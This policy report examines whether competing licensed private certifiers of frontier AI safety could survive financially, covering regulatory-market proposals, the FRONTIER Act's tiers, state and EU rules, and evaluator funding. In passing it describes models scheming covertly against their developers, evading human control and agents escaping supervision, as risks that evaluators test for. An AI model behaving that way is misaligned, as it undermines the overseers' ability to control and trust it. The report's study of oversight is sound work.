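# Can Competing Private Certifiers of AI Safety Sustain Themselves?

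## What is a market of competing AI safety certifiers?

A market of competing AI safety certifiers is a form of regulation in which several government-licensed private organisations sell safety assessments to AI developers. Each developer chooses its certifier. The government decides what the assessments must achieve and polices the certifiers. The idea entered the AI policy literature at the end of 2019, and versions of it appear in recent US bills and laws, where the certifiers are called "independent verification organisations", or IVOs.

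The proposals matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of what an outsider needs to judge such a model is held inside the company, including the training data, internal test results, safeguards and versions that only staff use. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) contrasts this with cars and medical devices, which a regulator can buy, take apart and test against public science. Academic laboratories cannot rebuild a frontier model to see how it behaves, because training one costs tens of millions of dollars. A government can therefore rely on what developers report, build a large technical staff of its own, or have a third party inspect the models.

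### Evaluation, audit, certification and private regulation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four terms for examining AI systems and their developers. An "evaluation" is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. "Verification" confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. An "assessment" involves either or both of these activities. An "audit" is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's records, technology and claims, which ends in some degree of assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

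Suppose a developer says its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Testing the model with hard virology questions is an evaluation. Checking that the product actually runs the filter the company described is verification. An auditor might do both, then interview staff, read the minutes of the release decision and examine models the company keeps internal, before concluding whether the company follows its own safety policy.

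Certification adds a formal declaration that a developer meets a published standard, and this declaration brings legal protection, a sales contract or permission to operate. A private regulator also writes the detailed requirements and can penalise clients that breach them. In this report, "certifier" means any of these private bodies, and "private regulator" means one that can also write rules and impose penalties.

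The distinction between evaluation and certification affects how large the market could be. A developer can buy evaluations of one model from several specialists, and developers already hire outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research to test their models. A developer has much less reason to buy the same certificate twice. An active market in evaluations is therefore weak evidence that a market in certification would sustain itself.

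### The three-party model

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a market. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their model has three parties: government, private regulators, and the "targets" of regulation, which here are AI developers.

1. Government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve. An outcome may be a metric, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
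2. Private organisations, for-profit or non-profit, apply for a licence. To get one, an applicant must show that its methods achieve the outcomes.
3. Government obliges developers to buy regulatory services from a licence-holder. The developer picks one and may later switch to another.
4. The private regulator turns the outcomes into concrete demands on its clients: tests, monitoring software, security measures, procedures for complaints. It draws its power to impose requirements and collect fines partly from the contract and partly from government authorisation.
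5. Government audits the private regulators and measures their results. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

In Hadfield's account, a developer in good standing with its private regulator is also in good standing with the government, and one that doesn't hire a private regulator faces penalties.

Hadfield and Clark work through the case of biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harm it can do. A group of experts would judge licence applicants by a general principle, that their testing must warrant high confidence that skilled attackers cannot use the model to get closer to making certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as "high confidence" as they went, re-examining licence-holders often in the early years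 and adding more specific criteria or metrics as knowledge grew.

Under conventional regulation, the state writes the detailed rules itself. Under performance-based regulation, the state sets a required result and the regulated company finds a way to achieve it. In a regulatory market, an independent third party finds the method instead. The United States already has something close to this in finance, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes and enforces rules for securities brokers. However, it has no competitor. Hadfield notes that the 1938 law behind the arrangement allowed for more than one such body, and that some critics think the Authority, as a monopoly, has come to behave like a branch of government.

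### Why competition, and over what

Hadfield and Clark want to license several private regulators because of what they call the technical deficit. Nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well, and inventing the methods will take money and engineers that public agencies do not have. A single licensed regulator would deal with their other concern, the democratic deficit, which is the habit of letting industry and its standards committees decide how much risk the public should bear.

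The investment argument goes back to Clark and Hadfield's first joint paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). To give a rough sense of the imbalance between public and private research funding, the paper compared the US National Science Foundation's entire 2017 spending, about $6 billion, with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and development that year. If developers must buy regulatory services, investors have a reason to fund the people who can supply them. A safety team could leave a company like OpenAI, turn its research into testing tools, prove to a government that the tools work, and sell them to the whole industry. This works only if the suppliers keep competing. Clark and Hadfield observe that standards bodies compete until one standard wins, after which the field can stagnate.

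Competition is also meant to lower costs, because a regulator whose clients can leave has a reason to drop requirements that achieve nothing. It is also meant to encourage a variety of methods. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition that all aim at equal treatment of demographic groups. Three check the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes panels of people, similar to juries. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and each company picks one licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. Having several licensed regulators also makes it more credible that a government would revoke a licence, since clients could switch to another regulator.

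Hadfield and Clark say that developers should compare private regulators only on cost and efficiency, not on how well they achieve the public goals. The licence is supposed to ensure that every regulator achieves the outcomes government has set. A regulator wins customers by achieving them more cheaply and loses its licence if it fails to achieve them. This restriction makes sense because the company under scrutiny buys the service, while the public gets most of the benefit of strictness. Companies left to choose their own level of strictness would probably choose a low one.

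However, this separation holds only as far as the government can measure outcomes. Road accidents are frequent, so an agency can compare one regulator's fleet with another's after a year or so. There is no comparable data on attacks with AI-designed pathogens. In the biological weapons example, the outcome is a level of confidence that a panel of experts has to estimate. A regulator under price pressure could save money by testing less thoroughly, and its results might look no different from other regulators' for a long time. Hadfield accepts this dependence, writing that the integrity of the model "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate these bodies effectively.

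A fixed threshold also gives a private regulator little reason to outperform it. *Both eyes open* (2023), by contrast, presents a formal model of regulatory markets in which private regulators compete for AI companies as clients but may also compete to meet the government's targets, and the government sets their incentives. Whether competition improves safety or only cuts costs depends a good deal on which of these designs a legislature adopts.

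### From drones to frontier models

Hadfield had proposed markets for regulation in general in her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. She and Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI in the December 2019 preprint. Their worked example was commercial drones, and the danger they considered was adversarial attack, in which someone crafts inputs to make a model go wrong. A later preprint, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), kept the rules on licensing and competition in nearly the same words, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published the paper in 2026.

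The rules hardly changed over those years, but by 2026 the leading example was the red-teaming of frontier models. The first examples had been drones, banks and self-driving cars, fields that can have many regulated companies. The scheme now had to work for an industry with very few firms. Clark had meanwhile moved to Anthropic, one of those firms, which would itself have to buy the service.

### Ball's voluntary version

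In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of his main inspirations, but he makes participation voluntary. Under his proposal, a legislature empowers a commission to license private bodies that are technically and legally credible and independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. If a developer opts in, the body audits it once a year and certifies that it meets the standards.

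Certification would earn a developer legal protection, called a safe harbour. In the United States, people can sue under tort law for harm they suffer, but it is unsettled how far an AI developer is liable for what its customers do with a model. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over misuse by others. It would stay liable for harm from its own use of its models, for breaches of statutes such as consumer protection law, and for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. Ball also offers weaker forms, such as a protection that lapses above $500 million in property damage, or a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant could rebut. The private body can withdraw a certificate from a developer that does not comply. The commission can revoke the body's own licence, in which case all its clients lose their protection at once.

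Ball wants several certifiers for reasons close to Hadfield and Clark's. Competition should limit how complicated and expensive rules become, and it should encourage experiments, including with AI systems that write tests and monitor compliance. He adds that certifiers could specialize in niches such as open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), start-ups that build agents on other companies' models, robotics, or biology. Niches would bring in customers beyond the frontier developers. But some niches may have only one certifier, so a market with five certifiers could still offer most clients no choice.

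Ball's scheme differs from the mandatory model in two ways that affect whether certifiers could survive and stay strict. First, demand is uncertain, because developers will stay out if they think the safe harbour is worth less than the fees and the intrusion. Ball regards this as a virtue because it makes the scheme compete with ordinary liability law. Second, the common standard is looser. Ball's commission would license certifiers on their technical capability and punish negligence. Numerical targets would come later, if at all, once data on real incidents exist. Until then, certifiers would compete on their technical standards as well as on price, without the measured outcomes that are meant to hold Hadfield and Clark's regulators to the same level.

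### Four tests of viability

A market of either kind can have a statute and a register of licence-holders and still fail to do what its designers want. Four tests determine whether it is viable.

1. **Certifiers cover their costs.** Their income has to pay for specialist staff, secure facilities and research into new methods, year after year. Hadfield expects non-profit bodies to combine fees with philanthropy. A body that lives on grants passes this test for as long as the donors keep giving.
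2. **At least two or three certifiers remain.** They must offer services that the same client could use. One certifier is a monopoly, and a market of two is a single failure away from becoming one.
3. **Clients can switch, and certifiers can lose business.** A developer that would need a year and a second disclosure of its secrets to change certifier has little real choice, however many names are on the register.
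4. **Standards do not fall.** Certified developers must go on meeting the level of safety that government set. As models become more capable, the testing has to become more demanding merely to keep that level.

A market must pass all four tests at once, and a measure that helps with one can hurt another. A cap on market share may keep a third certifier in business but stop clients from moving to the certifier they prefer. Easy switching keeps certifiers alert but also makes it easy for clients to leave a strict one.

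Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, it will be "difficult to sustain a competitive market of ...", because each regulator needs several clients and must also be at risk of losing some of them. The passage is nearly identical in their original preprint and the published article. They suggest limits on market share and rules to reduce the cost of switching, and they hope that licensing across many countries will add scale. Elsewhere in both papers, they imagine five or ten private regulators overseeing 1,000 companies, or 100 to 200 clients each, to show how much easier the government's task would become.

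## How many developers would have to buy certification?

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would probably require five to eight companies to hire a licensed certifier. Even eight would be less than 1% of the 1,000 companies in Hadfield and Clark's illustration. Congress had not passed the act, a House bill of July 2026, by December. California has enacted a law on IVOs, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. Connecticut has created a pilot for companies that want certification, and Virginia is studying the idea.

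### Counting developers, projects, releases and assessments

Demand for certification can be counted in four units. A developer is a client that signs a contract. A frontier training project is one effort to train a new model, and a developer may run several a year. A release puts a new or substantially changed model into use. An assessment is a single audit or report. The choice of unit matters because a law can increase the work for certifiers without adding clients. If five developers each needed a certificate for ten releases a year, certifiers would share fifty jobs a year but still have only five clients among them.

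Most of these laws identify frontier developers by the amount of computing used to train their models, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ operations (1 followed by 25 zeros), and the FRONTIER Act sets one ten times higher, at 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak speed performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. Reaching the EU's threshold costs about $14 million, which many more companies can afford.

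The number of models above these lines is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. These 90% intervals count every model ever trained above the line, including retired ones. The paper also forecasts the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Its median forecast for these is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with little growth. This figure is the better guide to certification work at the frontier, because the larger totals come mostly from the falling cost of training a model above a fixed line.

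There are far fewer developers than models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have very probably trained models above 10²⁶ operations, though companies seldom publish their training compute, so this is a judgement based on the scale of their models and data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also train large models and could afford a run of that size. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ probably adds Mistral in France and several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

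Only some of these developers are realistic customers for a certifier licensed in Washington or Brussels. The American companies and Mistral have staff, revenue or assets in the United States or the EU, so a regulator there can fine them. A Chinese company that sells access to its models in those markets is formally subject to the same laws. But certification of the kind in the FRONTIER Act requires access to internal records, employees and computer systems, and neither Beijing nor Washington seems likely to welcome an American-licensed inspector into a Chinese laboratory. A company with no local office that only publishes model weights for download is even harder for these regulators to reach. The estimates below therefore leave out Chinese developers.

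Suppose that each of five to eight developers starts one to three frontier training projects a year and releases three to six new or substantially changed models. The industry would then have 5 to 24 projects and 15 to 48 releases a year. These figures are illustrative, though Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models a year falls near the middle of the range for projects. Releases outnumber projects because a developer can adapt one trained model into several products.

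### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers buy

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face audits twice a year under that draft. The July text, as introduced, names no companies. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it uses financial criteria to define two higher tiers.

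| Tier | Gross revenue over the previous 36 months | AI development spending over the same period | What the developer must buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Nothing |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

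To enter a tier, a developer must meet both the revenue and AI spending thresholds, counting its affiliates' figures with its own. The thresholds are three-year totals, so they are easier to reach than they look. The top tier begins at an average of about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion a year in AI spending.

The test that decides a company's status varies by company. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon earn many times the revenue threshold from businesses much older than their AI models, and each spends far more than $10 billion on AI, so their status depends on whether they have trained a model of the required size. For a start-up, the spending test is the hard one to meet. A company could buy a 10²⁶ training run for about $140 million and remain well short of $1 billion in spending. It would then have to publish reports about its models but would not have to hire anyone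 to check them. A rich laboratory with no product to sell would be exempt from both purchase duties because it would have no revenue.

On these tests, the top tier very probably contains OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would join them if they have crossed the compute line, which gives the estimate of five to eight. The middle tier might add a few more, such as Mistral or a heavily funded American start-up, so perhaps eight to twelve companies in total must buy an audit. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, similarly described the target as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

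The bill's definition of an affiliate could slightly change how many developers would have to buy certification. US securities law usually covers companies that control one another directly or through intermediaries, but the bill mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it may leave out a direct parent company, so a laboratory that reaches a tier only with its parent's revenue could argue that it falls below that tier. This looks like a drafting error that a later version would fix.

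The bill would also produce an official count of large frontier developers. They would have to register each year and pay a fee, and the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would publish the list.

#### The audit and the IVO assessment

The two purchases serve different purposes. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has kept the commitments in its own published safety framework. The auditor must be technically competent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, but the auditor does not need an IVO licence. An accounting firm that hired or contracted with AI specialists could therefore sell these audits.

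The IVO assesses whether the framework, and the company's actual handling of risk, are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping with weapons or evading human control. The assessment covers models that staff use internally as well as those on sale. Only a licensed IVO can do the assessment, and only very large developers have to buy it, so competition among licensed certifiers would depend on the five to eight companies in the top tier.

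Each of them would hire an IVO for continuing work. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any weaknesses, and the IVO has another seven to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate. If the IVO decides that new information undermines an earlier finding, it must file a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time, for example after a serious incident.

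The minimum number of compulsory assessments depends on the size of the tiers. If *L* companies need a yearly audit and *V* of them are in the top tier, the total is at least *L* + 2*V* assessments a year. The minimum is 18 if eight companies need audits and five are in the top tier, and 28 if twelve need audits and eight are in the top tier. Licensed IVOs would write 10 to 16 of these assessments, under five to eight contracts.

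How often a developer releases models does not directly change these totals. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it deployed a new or substantially modified model, but the developer would write that report itself. A company that doubled its releases would create more work for its IVO but no demand for a second one.

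The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments is the most likely source of additional business for a rival IVO. The Under Secretary may use this power to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. Such a check would be most useful if a different IVO did it, but the bill doesn't specify who would. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who take on the same duties of independence and confidentiality. A biology testing group could support itself this way without competing for a developer's main contract.

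#### Who chooses, who pays and what the developer gets

The developer chooses its own IVO, since the bill requires it to "retain" one and gives the government no power to assign one. The bill expressly allows a developer to pay its compliance auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of income. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* predicts that developers will in practice select and pay their IVOs, which is the client-pays model.

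A developer that pays for an IVO mainly gets compliance. Failing to hire an IVO, or refusing it access, could cost the developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The independent verification section protects IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, but it does not give developers similar protection. A model also does not need a certificate before release. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. If it finds less serious problems, the result is recommended corrections and publicity.

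So demand under this bill would be compulsory and fairly predictable, which is better for certifiers than Ball's voluntary scheme. But a developer would have little reason to buy more than the minimum.

#### The timetable and the thresholds

A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within one year of the first licence going to an organisation with the capacity to take on a client. The Under Secretary would first have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules, and applicants would then need time to qualify. If licensing took six months, the deadline would fall about two years after enactment.

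This sequence prevents the law from requiring a service that nobody sells. But the countdown to the requirement starts when the first IVO is capable, even if there is no second. If others were slow to qualify, the first could sign contracts with most top-tier developers before it had a competitor, and a few early contracts would be a large part of the market.

The bill's sponsors seem to have recognised that competition might not develop by itself. Section 7 would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs, covering the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity to meet demand, barriers to entry and threats to their independence from the AI industry. The GAO could recommend changes to keep IVOs independent, but it could not license more of them or bring in more clients.

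The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, which could reduce the number of clients. Lowering them to cover smaller companies would take an amendment by Congress. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account inflation, cheaper hardware and more efficient training methods. If they stayed where they are, the number of clients would probably grow slowly as costs fell and budgets rose. Raising them to keep pace with the frontier would hold the number roughly where it is now.

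### Where the bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred that day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session opens on 3 January 2027.

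The bill's contents may change before a vote. In November, voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hopes the House will approve a summer AI bill before the session ends, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The newspaper reports that this bill would fund a federal AI standards centre at $100 million a year, but does not identify it as the FRONTIER Act.

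The dispute over state law matters most for the number of customers. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. States could not then create more customers for certifiers by requiring audits of companies below the federal tiers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's summary of 19 November replaced this ban with a federal minimum, which would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

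Under a floor, states could help certifiers either by requiring smaller developers to buy audits, which would bring in new clients, or by requiring more of the largest developers, which would bring in more work from existing clients. Only new clients would make a certifier better able to survive losing one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, also with a federal floor. His existing AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold differently, covering systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It mainly requires companies to keep the ability to shut such systems down.

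### State laws: registers of sellers, few obliged buyers

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire an IVO. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), states this expressly, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the law a voluntary framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them.

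Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. The first AI version made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer sued for personal injury or property damage could have escaped liability by proving that a designated private body had certified its model. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, one of the weaker protections that Ball suggests. Later amendments dropped the presumption too. Under the enacted law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is only relevant in such a lawsuit, not conclusive.

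That is a small reward, because a developer accused of carelessness would probably try to present an independent audit as evidence anyway, and the new law mainly settles that the court may consider it. An audit also leaves a written record of any weaknesses the auditor found, which a claimant's lawyers could ask to see. Some developers may still buy one to reassure customers or to show compliance with California's separate transparency law, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Neither motive guarantees a certifier steady income. AI Frontiers' description of SB 813 as a failed bill with a liability shield is out of date on both points.

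A developer that volunteers can choose its own IVO and pay it reasonable market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. The law covers AI systems and models in general, with no minimum size, so a hospital software company could be a client as well as OpenAI. The possible market is therefore much broader than frontier developers.

SB 813 could also reduce the number of separate purchases, because it requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports and audits that companies have prepared for substantially similar requirements. A developer that had paid for an assessment under federal law might submit the same document in California rather than pay for and undergo a second assessment. Adding up the customers under each law would therefore overstate demand for certification.

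The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The rules apply to auditors rather than their customers, but a registry could make auditors easier to find and compare, which might encourage some companies to hire one.

Connecticut has attached a clearer benefit to certification. An omnibus AI law enacted in spring 2026 created a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The law does not guarantee them a minimum number of customers. AI Frontiers reports that certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. The pilot could provide the first evidence of how much companies will pay for partial legal protection. But if few companies apply, it will be hard to tell whether they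 thought the protection was too weak or preferred to wait for federal law.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its governor approved HB 797, which concerns a framework for IVOs, on 8 April 2026, and the law took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The state has directed a commission to study the model, according to AI Frontiers, but a study does not create customers for certifiers.

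### Europe buys evaluations more than certificates

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. The company that provides such a model must evaluate it, test it against attack, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep it secure. The Act does not require the company to hire an outsider for any of this. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, and can appoint independent experts it chooses to help. The EU's private certifiers, known as notified bodies, examine certain high-risk products but not general-purpose models.

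More demand comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their systemic-risk models. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe and when the company searches properly but fails to find a qualified evaluator.

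The signatories likely to have models above the threshold are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Of these, xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. So about seven companies have a reason to pay for outside evaluation in Europe, and six of them already appear in the American count. The companies choose their evaluators. Because the commitment applies to each model, a company with several new models may need several rounds of testing.

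Developers can split evaluations among specialists, so this income supports testing groups more than competing certifiers. There is also an exception for developers that look for an evaluator and fail to find one, so a shortage of evaluators reduces the obligation instead of raising evaluators' fees.

### The promises of September 2026

Some developers have promised to go further than the law requires. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this commitment. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported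 that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord's signatories are the five companies most likely to fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier, plus Nvidia. Their number is independent support for an estimate of five to eight, since the White House was also trying to bring in the leading developers. If each kept its promise, external auditors would have six clients without any new law.

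However, these would be unreliable clients. A company that has made a voluntary promise can narrow the auditor's access, choose a gentler auditor or stop paying when money is short, and the government could not fine it. An embedded evaluator also needs long, close contact with one company, which may produce better assessments than a yearly visit but makes changing evaluators harder. Nor does this arrangement require a licence or a certificate. The promises are stronger evidence that leading developers will tolerate outside scrutiny than that they will support a competitive market for certification.

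### One small group under several laws

Most of these measures reach the same companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be clients under the FRONTIER Act, have signed the European code and have joined the White House accord. A new state law that used the 10²⁶ threshold would mostly cover them again. Adding up the rows below would therefore count the same companies several times. Excluding Chinese developers, the measures together cover about eight to twelve companies with a legal duty or a formal promise to bring in outsiders, and only five to eight of them would ever have to hire a licensed IVO.

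| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What a covered developer must buy | Obliged customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill before the House | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months | None now; 5–8 if enacted (estimate) |
| FRONTIER Act, large and very large developers | Bill before the House | Yearly compliance audit by an independent third party | None now; 8–12 if enacted, including the 5–8 above (estimate) |
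| California SB 813 | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing | 0 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Nothing; creates a registry of auditors | 0 (estimate) |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted; up to five IVOs | Nothing; certification helps a company in court | 0 (estimate) |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; study under way | Nothing | 0 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Nothing from a private certifier | 0 |
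| EU code of practice | In use; companies choose whether to sign | Outside evaluation of systemic-risk models, with exceptions | 0 for certification; about 7 for evaluation (estimate) |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Voluntary | Nothing by law | 0; 2 companies have pledged |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing by law; signatories promise an external auditor | 0; 6 companies have signed |

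## Who could do the certifying, and what does it cost?

No organisation appears to cover everything the FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to assess, from whether a model helps with weapons to how a company handles risk. The specialists that test frontier models today are small, and most focus on one kind of danger. The accounting and testing firms that certify much of the rest of the economy have far more staff and money, but little experience examining frontier models.

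### The specialist evaluators

METR, a non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It lists 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's US tax filing, it took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million. Contributions made up 99.7% of the income, and it earned nothing from selling services. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes its first large grant, about $17 million of the $38 million it shared with the research institute RAND.

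METR accepts no payment for assessing the risks of frontier models, though developers give it free use of those models. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, although its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had said it would accept them within limits. These rules protect its independence, but under a law that has developers hire and pay their certifier, METR would have to change its rules or certify at its donors' expense. If it charged nothing, it would undercut every rival that depended on fees.

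Apollo Research, which has offices in London and San Francisco, tests for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It charges for its work, generally asking for "fair market value", and refuses any payment that depends on the result (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). In January 2026 it changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) gave growing demand as the reason, and expected that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It has since raised a first round of investment, of undisclosed size, to build tools that monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still covers part of the research, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, earlier recommended a grant of about $2.2 million (*Apollo Research general support*).

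Another non-profit, FAR.AI, charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so as not to subsidise them, but its *We are committed to transparency* caps this income at 10% of its yearly revenue. With revenue of $10 million, FAR.AI could earn at most $1 million from all developers combined. That would probably not pay for a full-time team at even one of them, so FAR.AI could not act as an IVO without lifting the cap or finding much more money elsewhere.

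The best-funded specialist is probably Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs. It tests whether attackers could use a model for hacking and how well the model resists attacks. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, nearly ten times what METR spent in 2024, and already had "millions in annual revenue". It counts OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies it works with, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Investors who put in that much will want a market larger than eight developers, so Irregular and Apollo will probably also sell other security products. Those sales could help pay for staff and equipment that certification fees alone would not cover, but they could also give the companies a reason to please developers that buy the products.

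In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how they divide the work. Apollo looks for covert disobedience, METR examines alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to consulting than certification. Because they do different work, the four complement one another more than they compete.

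How these groups should be funded is still unsettled. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that evaluators need "a viable business model". The embedded-evaluator pledges of September created demand for evaluators without settling who would pay them.

### The larger firms that could enter

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers and works on audit methods and policy, but it does not plan to conduct audits itself. Its founder, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, said that accounting, assurance and testing firms could enter the business, or that start-ups could form to do it (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He suggested teams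 that combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing company, a safety non-profit and perhaps a university.

Accounting and consulting firms could easily pay for such a team. Deloitte alone has revenue of about $70 billion a year. These firms know how to examine records, interview staff and sign an opinion that others rely on. They would need more technical specialists for an IVO assessment, and could get them by buying a company that already employs some.

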